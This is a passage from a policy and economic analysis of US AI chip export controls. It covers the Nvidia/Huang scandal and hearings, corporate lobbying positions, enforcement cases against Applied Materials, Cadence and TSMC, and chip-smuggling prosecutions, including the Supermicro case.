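Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation as chief executive and director on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), and the company announced it the next day without giving a reason. ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) links the departure to reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese asset. The woman, Alice Huang, is a former executive of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips.

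The board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and the board has formed a new committee on national security and export controls.

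Some of what the government did in those eleven days is public. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Trump had telephoned twice, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let the board speak to administration officials for reassurance. It is unusual for a government to vouch for the head of a company it regulates, and doing so makes the threat of a severe penalty against Nvidia less credible.

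On 1 December, Huang answered questions from the two House committees behind closed doors for more than eleven hours. *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page record. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. Teter gave evidence the next day, and lawmakers said his account differed from Huang's, ABC News reported.

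The public hearing before the Senate Banking Committee followed on 3 December. Warren told Huang that the main question was how Nvidia had raised its profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had allowed it (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, was nearly as harsh.

Nvidia had long resisted admitting that its chips were being smuggled into China, and in 2025 Huang, its chief executive, declared that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Now he told Scott that smugglers were, regretfully, getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he said Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. He had also accepted, to the House committees, the need to combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules. The day before the Scott interview, Nvidia had announced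 an expanded compliance programme. The company was now offering to help stop the smuggling while still asking to sell.

The scandal has hurt Nvidia in Washington. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks it has made tighter controls more likely at the White House and in Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). Moolenaar and Mast called on Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and the House intelligence committee has asked Huang to testify at a classified hearing on 9 December.

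The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, in criminal investigations of chip smuggling, according to one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, as quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026).

### The companies that wanted tighter limits

Anthropic has been the most consistent corporate supporter of the controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and the company called for stronger action against smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that building AI that outperforms almost all people at almost everything will take millions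 of chips. He wrote that Chinese companies have skilled engineers and can smuggle or stockpile tens of thousands, but probably can't get millions if Washington enforces the rules. He concluded that the controls matter most in the few years when such AI first becomes possible.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls. It competes with Chinese model developers, and it buys enormous amounts of compute in a market where every chip that goes to China is one an American customer can't have. But it gave up some sales of its own in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. OpenAI took a middle position in 2025, asking the White House to keep a tiered system that shut China out but made it easier for friendly countries to buy chips.

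The cloud companies' support was less expected because they had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly backed the GAIN AI Act and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill. The claim about Amazon rests on the newspaper's sources.

The cloud companies' interests explain both positions fairly well. The diffusion rule limited where they could build data centres. The GAIN AI Act would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for scarce chips, which is very valuable to buyers of their size, and Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers. The Senate's text would also have eased licensing for trusted American companies that shipped chips to their own sites abroad.

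These customers were among the richest companies in the world, and a few of them could get most of the benefit, unlike the customers who, in Stigler's theory, stay out of such a fight.

### Would the limits hand China to Huawei?

Huang's central argument is that the controls give Huawei, the company they are meant to hold back, a protected home market. He argues that Chinese developers will buy accelerators from somebody, and if American companies can't sell to them, Huawei gets the revenue, spends it on better chips and spreads its research cost over more units. Chinese programmers then write their software for Huawei's machines instead of Nvidia's, and Huawei eventually sells the whole package abroad. In prepared remarks for the House committees, Huang compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the world's largest equipment supplier, and warned against repeating the mistake.

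The argument is serious, and AMD makes it too. Mills calls it plausible but notes that it also suits both companies' short-term revenue interests. Amodei's position could likewise be said to suit an interest in the supply of chips, so these interests don't settle who is right.

The strongest reply is that Beijing is already protecting Huawei's market. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales to customers based in China, all under American licences, were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling as many as its licences allowed, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year. The research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about half. Most of that fall is happening in the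 year Washington relaxed its rules.

Huang can answer that China turned to domestic suppliers because years of American controls taught it not to rely on American ones. That is probably true in part, but it isn't obvious that selling the H200 now would reverse the shift. The Chinese government has little reason to let its companies become dependent again on a supplier that Congress could cut off in the next defence bill.

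A second reply is that selling chips helps Chinese developers now, while a stronger Huawei is a problem for later. Chip sales should therefore matter more to someone who, like Amodei, expects the decisive advances in AI within a few years, and Huawei's growth should matter more to someone who expects a long contest over standards and market share. I think this difference in expectations explains most of the disagreement between the two chief executives, and export statistics can't resolve it.

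The 5G comparison is also weaker than it sounds. The United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment left by the time Huawei took the lead, whereas Nvidia dominates the world market for accelerators. Huawei struggles at least as much to make enough chips as to find buyers, so a protected market helps it less. This production constraint is why Anthropic also wants limits on chipmaking equipment.

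Chinese commentators make a version of Huang's case. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the state-run Global Times that further curbs could speed up Chinese innovation at the expense of American companies. China's foreign ministry nonetheless opposes the controls, which suggests that they do not simply benefit Huawei. Chorzempa's reading, which largely explains this opposition, is that Beijing wants its own technology but its companies also need advanced chips today. Chorzempa expects tighter limits to hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term and leaves open how much they will help its chip industry.

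### Toolmakers, ASML and server makers

The rest of the hardware chain has lobbied much more quietly. American toolmakers have mainly complained that their rivals face looser rules. In comments filed with BIS in January 2024, the SIA argued that foreign competitors could sell and service equipment in China that American companies could not, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA made similar points. They asked Washington to get allies to adopt similar controls, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. The MATCH Act now has much the same aim as these requests, though tightening the rules on allies may also provoke China into buying fewer American tools.

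ASML is the target of that campaign. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the American push to restrict its sales had become more economically motivated. ASML can also rely on the Dutch government to object on its behalf. None of this appears in American lobbying reports, so comparing spending in Washington would understate how active ASML is.

Intel has a different kind of access to the US government, which has owned about a tenth of the company since August 2025. Intel sells few accelerators, so it has had more to gain from subsidies and government orders than from a fight over accelerator controls.

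Server makers were not prominent in the fights over the GAIN AI Act or the AI OVERWATCH Act. Dell belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body that also includes the big cloud companies. The council warned the Biden administration against the diffusion rule in January 2025. This is lobbying through an association, which fits the second prediction, but the evidence is weak because Dell's lobbying is hard to separate from Microsoft's or Amazon's.

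### Margins, money at stake and China's share

The first prediction fits Nvidia well. If Huang's estimate of a $50 billion Chinese market is right, and Nvidia earned its usual gross margin of about 75% there, a year of full access would be worth $37.5 billion in gross profit. A $4.97 million campaign would then pay for itself if it raised the chance of that outcome by one part in 7,500. Nvidia's low spending before 2025 still needs explaining.

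Nvidia's gross margin can't explain why the lobbying multiplied, because the margin fell slightly over the same period, from 75% in the year to January 2025 to 71% in the year after. But policy changed. The diffusion rule and the H20 restriction put a large market at risk within four months, and a new president was willing to negotiate over both.

Rich companies also lobbied in opposite directions. Microsoft wanted Nvidia's sales to China restricted, while Nvidia and the much less profitable AMD wanted them protected. SK hynix and TSMC, whose operating margins are close to or above Nvidia's, took no prominent part in the two fights over accelerator sales. An observer could have predicted a company's side from whether it sold or bought accelerators, but not from its margin.

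China's share of sales also does not explain, on its own, how hard each company lobbied. In 2024, before the main restrictions on the H20, China accounted for about an eighth of Nvidia's revenue, about a quarter of AMD's and more than a third of revenue at the three American toolmakers. Yet the toolmakers did not run the loudest campaign.

The amount of profit at stake fits the pattern better than either measure. Each of the three toolmakers made between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year in gross profit on its Chinese sales, and the controls threatened only part of that. Nvidia stood to gain roughly ten times as much. It also had the American accelerator market nearly to itself, so it could expect to keep most of the gains from a successful campaign. The profit at stake is the margin multiplied by the size of the market and the company's share of it.

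By the autumn of 2026 Nvidia was earning very little in China and could sell nearly all its output in other countries, yet it was still lobbying hard. That year's profit alone doesn't explain the lobbying. The most likely reason is the one Huang gives, that a stronger Huawei would threaten Nvidia's profits outside China too, and in the years after the shortage ends.

The lobbying so far has not really tested the prediction about thin-margin firms. The prediction was that server makers would care less about bans than about the cost of checking customers, and that large and small makers would disagree over that cost. But the bills that drew the most lobbying were about bans. The Chip Security Act is closer to the server makers' business because its tracking requirements would affect machines they build and sell, but no campaign by them or public split between large and small makers has emerged.

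The next lobbying reports, due on 20 January 2027, will cover the last quarter of 2026, when the defence bill, the November rule on remote access and the hearings coincided.

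## Compliance by toolmakers, foundries and memory makers

The highly profitable companies near the start of the supply chain have mostly obeyed export controls, with three notable exceptions. Applied Materials misread a rule, staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knowingly broke one, and TSMC apparently failed to see who was behind a large order. No regulator has publicly accused ASML, Samsung or SK hynix of breaking the chip controls.

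### ASML under Dutch licences

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, under American pressure, and has not granted another.

It was harder to decide what to do about deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can use them to make 7-nanometre chips if it exposes each layer several times. Since 1 September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and later immersion models. It used licences that ran to the end of that year, but the government partly revoked one shortly before it expired. The United States had meanwhile restricted exports of two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch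 government took over the licensing of those two models in September 2024.

ASML kept selling China the older immersion machines for factories that make less advanced chips, along with simpler DUV machines that need no licence. It also kept servicing the machines it had already sold, although some parts and software updates need separate Dutch licences. Lithography machines need regular maintenance to keep printing accurately.

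The first American controls of October 2022 restricted what US citizens could do for advanced Chinese factories. Days later, ASML went further than the law required and told its American employees not to support any customers in China until it had worked out which ones the rules affected. ASML has disclosed only one possible breach of export rules, reporting in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential technical information.

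Complying with the export restrictions cost ASML little. In January 2024 the company expected them to affect sales equal to 10% to 15% of its 2023 sales in China, or €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion. That was about 3% to 4% of its total sales, which rose in 2024 anyway.

### Applied Materials' route through Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. SMIC had been a customer since its founding in 2000 and bought 180 tools from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how Applied kept supplying SMIC and includes the company's admission of the conduct.

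In spring 2020 Applied's trade compliance group expected Washington to restrict sales to SMIC and began planning a "dual-build" process. Applied's plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build each implanter, and a subsidiary in South Korea would finish and test it. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied an is-informed letter requiring a licence to ship such equipment to SMIC. The next day a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December, and the first machine left Korea for SMIC in March 2021.

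Applied's trade compliance group reasoned that work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. Its checklist gave great weight to hours of labour. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine met the checklist. But substantial transformation is a concept from customs law and appears nowhere in the export regulations. Applied had begun each machine in Massachusetts for a named Chinese buyer and had sent nearly all the parts to Korea from there, so BIS treated the finished machine as American.

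BIS counted 54 completed shipments and two attempts, worth a total of $126.25 million. The penalty was exactly twice that, $252.5 million. BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, often much less, according to a note on the legal site Mondaq. According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, this was the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei.

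BIS accepted that this was a misreading, and the main charge, engaging in prohibited conduct, doesn't require proof that the company knew it was breaking the rules. Applied also behaved in some ways like a firm that wanted to comply, requesting more than 100 licences for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. According to the company's account in Particle News, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

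Other facts fit less well. Applied used the Korean route for only one customer and kept shipping to all others from Gloucester. It stored some modules in Korea and shipped them on unaltered. Internal messages show managers worrying that SMIC would turn to foreign rivals while the licences were pending. Most plausibly, Applied sincerely believed its legal opinion but also badly wanted it to be true. It had filed over a thousand licence applications in the past and could have asked BIS for a ruling on the new process, but the order records no such request.

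The value of the SMIC account explains Applied's hurry better than the profit on the 56 machines does. At Applied's gross margin of about 47%, the machines brought in around $59 million in gross profit, less than a quarter of the penalty. But Applied believed that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year. If that figure refers to sales, the account produced around $470 million in gross profit a year, nearly twice the penalty. A company that could keep such a customer for even one extra year would come out ahead after paying the maximum penalty.

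To put more at risk, the settlement includes a three-year export ban, which BIS has suspended as long as Applied pays the fine and submits two audits of its China business, due in July 2027 and July 2028. About 90% of Applied's revenue came from abroad at the time of the violations, so an active ban would be ruinous. It would also hurt TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which all use Applied's tools, so the company may reasonably doubt that BIS would impose it over a late audit. The individuals responsible fared worse than the company. BIS (2026) noted that these compliance staff and senior executives no longer worked for Applied.

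### Cadence and the military university

Cadence sells chip design software at a gross margin above 80%. One of its customers in China was a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015 for work on supercomputers and nuclear explosive simulations. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc.* (2025), Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary exported design tools to the front at least 59 times before Cadence ended the relationship in September 2020.

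Cadence admitted that employees of the subsidiary acted knowingly, as BIS stressed when it announced the settlement. This makes the case the clearest deliberate breach among the upstream companies. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, with three years' probation expected. The criminal and civil penalties and the forfeiture cost it a net $140.6 million after the two agencies credited part of each other's fines. Forfeiture normally takes back the proceeds of a crime, so the $45 million Cadence forfeited is the best guide to what the software was worth. GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty* adds that Cadence earned only a 20% reduction because it did not cooperate fully.

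The Cadence case counts against the prediction that high-margin firms with a large legal business rarely make sales they know to be illegal. Cadence as a whole had almost nothing to gain from the forbidden sales, which averaged about $8 million a year over more than five years, while its total revenue in 2020 was $2.7 billion. It put more than $300 of legal sales at risk for each forbidden dollar, so by the inequality for a profit-maximising firm, the forbidden sales were worth making only if the chance of detection was below about 0.3%.

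Its local staff may have had different incentives. A sales manager in a subsidiary benefits from meeting this year's target, while shareholders across the Pacific bear most of the loss if the government discovers a violation years later. The model treats a company as one decision-maker, which was probably wrong here because high future profits deter only the people who expect to share in them.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

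TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020 to comply with American rules, according to its 2024 annual report. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's leading accelerators, and found TSMC silicon inside. At about the same time, TSMC halted shipments to a client whose chips had ended up with Huawei (Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese governments that month.

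The client was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered the chips as if they were its own products. In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) described Sophgo as a front for Huawei that had obtained millions of processor dies in 2023 and 2024. It put the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. That many dies is plausible, since if a 7-nanometre wafer costs around $10,000 and holds 60 large dies before defects, $500 million buys about three million dies. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025).

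In its defence, TSMC told investors that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who finally uses its chips, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits* (2025). This is partly fair, because a foundry sends wafers to a packager and may never see the finished product. But it also holds the complete layout of each chip, and TSMC had made earlier Ascend processors for Huawei before 2020. A careful comparison of the layouts might have raised questions about a little-known designer that suddenly wanted huge numbers of large AI dies.

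No public evidence suggests that TSMC knew, so the failure appears to have been weak customer checks. The prediction about neglect was that such failures would occur mainly at thin-margin firms, but TSMC's gross margin was above 50% at the time.

In April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, the South China Morning Post reported. That is twice the value of $500 million of wafers, so the estimate probably starts from the legal maximum. In the letter of 6 August 2026, Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, still called the penalty "potential", and no settlement had become public by early December.

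BIS changed the rule in January 2025 without waiting for a settlement, imposing a presumption on foundries that covers advanced chips made on a 16-nanometre process or better. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries had followed that rule from the start. BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether part of the foundry rule still applied, and Moolenaar was asking BIS to remove that doubt. The foundries seem not to have used it as an excuse not to comply.

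The rule of November 2026 also stopped TSMC from deciding for itself, based on computing power and other features, that certain Chinese designs fell outside the controls. Before the rule took effect, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, though Reuters could not verify under what arrangements TSMC made those chips. Two people familiar with the matter said that TSMC had halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer held an American licence. It will generally offer those customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung has reportedly suspended some shipments too.

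TSMC's new guidance also covers parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Japan, Europe or the United States. These checks might have caught Sophgo. The burden of monitoring is also shifting to chip designers, who have until 31 December 2026 to apply for BIS approval. Quarterly reports are now required for designers that are "authorised" but not yet approved, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The approved list already includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple, but no company from mainland China.

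### The Korean memory plants in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. By most estimates, each plant makes about 40% of its owner's total output of that product. Both plants need American tools and spare parts, and for years both companies held "validated end-user" status, which let them receive these without a licence for each shipment.

BIS withdrew that status in 2025, effective at the end of the year. According to Fortune (2025), BIS said it was closing "export control loopholes" that put American companies at a disadvantage. The decision also covered a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC lost a similar, unpublished permission for its Nanjing factory. BIS said it intended to license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. At the turn of the year, the government granted Samsung,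 SK hynix and TSMC annual approvals for 2026.

Neither Korean company had broken a rule, but the permissions give both a strong reason to comply, because being refused one could slowly shut down a factory. If SK hynix makes 40% of its ordinary memory in Wuxi, the profit at risk there is far larger than any fine in this section. The threat works partly because the companies have already spent billions of dollars on buildings and machines that they cannot easily move.

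Export controls are weaker for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). After BIS controlled HBM sales to China in December 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that Samsung memory had still reached Chinese buyers through a distributor, in cheap packages from which the buyers could unsolder it. The rule treated memory already packaged with a processor differently from loose memory, so this looks more like use of a loophole than a violation. It suggests that a memory maker selling through middlemen has the same trouble with hidden buyers that TSMC had.

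### The fines beside the profits

The shares below use operating profit in the last full financial year before each settlement, and 2025 for TSMC.

| Company | What went wrong | Value of goods | Penalty | Share of yearly operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Misreading of the rule | $126 million | $252.5 million | 3% of about $8.3 billion |
| Cadence | Deliberate breach by subsidiary's staff | about $45 million | $140.6 million | 10% of about $1.35 billion |
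| TSMC | Weak customer checks | about $500 million | possibly $1 billion, undecided | 1.6% of about $62 billion |
| ASML | No company breach found | – | – | – |
| Samsung, SK hynix | No breach found | – | – | – |

Applied's penalty equaled about 11 days of its operating profit and Cadence's about 38. TSMC's would equal six, although its forbidden shipments were the most valuable. The legal maximum depends on the value of the goods, not the seller's size, so the same shipment costs a richer company a smaller share of its income.

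The penalties look stiffer and more alike when compared with the profit on the goods. Each is roughly 3.5 to 4.5 times the gross profit on the prohibited sales. If the penalties were the only deterrent, BIS would need to catch about one in four such violations to make them unprofitable on average.

A company's size may also make BIS less lenient. Fisher-Owens, a commentator quoted by the trade-risk analysis firm Kharon, thought the scale of Applied's business had this effect. That could explain why Applied paid the maximum penalty, though it was still only 3% of the company's yearly profit.

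### Why giving up a market can be cheap

Suppose a toolmaker can build 100 machines a year and earns €30 million of gross profit on each, or €3 billion in all. China buys 20 of them. If a ban on sales to China takes effect when no other customers are waiting, the company loses €600 million, a fifth of its gross profit. If 20 other customers are waiting, it sells the machines to them and loses only any extra that Chinese buyers would have paid. If only five are waiting, it loses €450 million.

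A supplier with a long order backlog can refuse a customer without losing profit that year. But the refused customer can still buy from a competitor and stay with it, in which case the supplier also loses later orders, service contracts and upgrades. Only a supplier without competitors avoids this risk. In EUV machines, ASML has both a backlog and no competitors. Its total backlog was about €39 billion at the end of 2023, well over a year's sales, and a Chinese foundry that can't buy its EUV machines has no other supplier. ASML does compete with Nikon in immersion machines, but Japan restricts those exports too.

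Applied may have had full order books in 2021 and 2022, when the chip industry was booming and the company said parts shortages were holding back its sales. If order books were all that mattered, it should have been content to sell its implanters to another customer. It kept selling to SMIC because foreign competitors could make most of what SMIC bought, and it expected a lost customer to stay lost. Full order books therefore do little to encourage compliance when the buyer has a good alternative.

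Cadence can supply every customer because copying software costs almost nothing. An extra licence for a Chinese university displaces no other sale, so Cadence always loses the full margin when it refuses one. Any argument that the AI boom makes compliance cheap therefore doesn't apply to chip-design software, however concentrated that market is.

In 2023 TSMC was short of advanced packaging capacity, but weak sales of phones and computers had left its 7-nanometre lines underused. Sophgo wanted the 7-nanometre process, and turning it away would have left machines idle. TSMC therefore lacked the usual reason to choose among customers, though there is no evidence that this made it ask fewer questions about Sophgo.

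The US government has begun to make export licences conditional on chip supply. Under the January 2026 rule that opened case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, BIS requires the exporter to certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that production for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips. An exporter would find it hard to certify this honestly while foundries can sell every wafer they make.

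### Did the shortage improve compliance?

The timing of these cases looks favourable at first. Cadence's exports ended in 2020, Applied's last attempt was in July 2022, and the Sophgo orders stopped in 2024, about when AI companies were using up the supply of advanced packaging. No public case against a toolmaker, foundry or memory maker concerns conduct in 2025 or 2026. In November 2026 TSMC cut off Chinese customers within about a day of the new rule.

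That pattern is much weaker evidence than it seems, because regulators are slow. Almost five years passed between Cadence's last known export and its plea, and more than three and a half between Applied's last attempt and its settlement. With similar delays, violations committed in 2025 and 2026 would become public between 2028 and 2031.

Three other changes during the shortage could explain better behaviour just as well. Foundries have had to presume that advanced chips are restricted since January 2025. TSMC has also been under investigation, which would make any company careful. Finally, penalties have become tougher. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) states that penalties in export cases have reached new highs, eighteen times the level under President Biden. That multiple is hard to reconcile with Seagate's $300 million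 penalty, which dates from the Biden years, and the departments issued the statement to defend their handling of Megaspeed, the Singapore buyer of Nvidia chips. Still, companies that read about Applied's maximum fine had reason to believe that BIS was getting stricter.

SK hynix comes closest to a clean comparison, since it went from heavy losses in 2023 to very high profits in 2026. It has no known breach from either period. Its record therefore gives no sign that losses make memory makers reckless, and it can't show whether scarcity makes them more compliant, because there was no visible misconduct to correct.

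## Compliance by server makers and resellers

Most public cases of AI chip smuggling start after Nvidia has sold the chip, in the part of the chain where margins are thinnest. By 17 November 2026, federal prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Justice and Commerce Departments' joint statement on Megaspeed. Most of the accused ran small companies or worked as brokers. One is a co-founder of Supermicro, which sold about $22 billion of equipment in the year to June 2025. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

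### From Nvidia to the final user

Server makers, which buy most of Nvidia's accelerators, ship directly to their largest customers. Smaller orders usually go through a distributor and then a reseller.

The table is based on a hypothetical server with eight B200 accelerators at $32,000 each and $44,000 of other parts. The assumed gross margins are 11% for the server maker, 7% for the distributor and, as a guess, 10% for the reseller.

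| Firm | Direct costs | Price charged | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (eight accelerators) | $51,000 | $256,000 | $205,000 |
| Server maker | $300,000 | $337,000 | $37,000 |
| Distributor | $337,000 | $362,000 | $25,000 |
| Reseller | $362,000 | $402,000 | $40,000 |

Nvidia earns twice as much as the other three combined. Visiting an overseas buyer's data centre might cost $50,000, which is more than any of the three earns on one server but only 2% of the distributor's gross profit on an order of 100. Thin margins therefore make such checks unaffordable mainly on small orders.

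American law generally puts the duty to get a licence on whoever sends the goods abroad. A server maker that ships from California to Malaysia is the exporter and has to find out who will use the machine. When a reseller in Alabama sells a server to a company in Florida, nothing leaves the country, so the reseller breaks no export rule unless it knows that the buyer means to export the machine illegally. Being aware of a high probability that the buyer will do so counts as knowing, so a seller that ignores obvious warning signs may still be liable. The Florida company becomes the exporter if it ships the server abroad, and a foreign buyer that resells it across another border takes on the duty in turn, so the duty may end up with the smuggler.

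### The prosecutions

The table lists the main American cases. The August 2025 row comes from Chia's *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips*, the December 2025 row from a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo, and the rest from the Justice Department. Indicted defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

| Announced | Accused | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals | Chips worth millions of dollars |
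| November 2025 | Four people, including the owner of an Alabama electronics company | 400 A100 accelerators exported, two further exports stopped |
| December 2025 | A smuggling ring | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 accelerators |
| March 2026 | A Supermicro co-founder, its Taiwan general manager and a contractor | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks |
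| March 2026 | A Chinese national and two Americans | Chips worth millions of dollars, which the three allegedly tried to buy |
| October 2026 | The owner of a California computer company | More than $300 million of servers |

The November 2025 case shows how small the sellers can be. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that Brian Raymond's Alabama company supplied the accelerators and that a Florida front company exported them. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and one of 50 H200s. The group received more than $3.89 million from China. If all of that paid for the 400 A100s, each chip sold for about $9,700, roughly its ordinary price.

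The owner arrested in October 2026 is Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer, a company based near Los Angeles. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government. The alleged purchases ran from 2023 through 2024, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). At a 10% gross margin, $300 million of sales would yield $30 million in gross profit, plenty to pay for customer checks.

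In the smaller March 2026 case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* accuses Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of seeking chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China. Nvidia says in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and got no processors from it. Nvidia's checks may well have worked here, but a buyer it turns away can still approach a reseller with weaker checks.

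### The case tied to Supermicro

In the largest case, described in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Neither the manufacturer nor the defendants had an export licence.

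The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom AP described as a Chinese electronics executive in *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted technology partly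 on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro, whose compliance team audited the customer in August 2025, by misleading the auditors. Supermicro told CRN that it was not a defendant (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). Fortune (2026) noted that the company had broken export rules before. It has also received a grand jury subpoena, which is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. Patel (2026) writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's lawyer disclosed the subpoena and that the court then moved the trial from November to March 2027.

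Supermicro's gross margin was 11% in its 2025 financial year, so $2.5 billion of servers would have earned it about $275 million in gross profit. If the machines resembled the server in the earlier example, Nvidia made about $1.5 billion in gross profit on their chips. Nvidia gained little from the diversion itself, because in a shortage other buyers would probably have taken the same chips.

The possible penalty is also much larger relative to profit for a server maker than for a company higher up the chain. The maximum fine on $510 million of servers is just over $1 billion, more than three-quarters of Supermicro's operating profit for the year, while Applied Materials lost 3% of its operating profit. Server makers therefore have strong reasons to avoid violations.

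That makes the alleged conduct harder to explain. The Cadence case involved staff at a distant subsidiary who stood to lose little if the parent company suffered, whereas a co-founder on the board normally has a large personal stake in the company. If a jury convicts Liaw, the case will be evidence against the idea that future profit restrains the people who share in it. It would also be evidence against the prediction that large server makers leave deliberate diversion to small sellers, although the company itself may have had no part in the diversion.

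### How many chips got through

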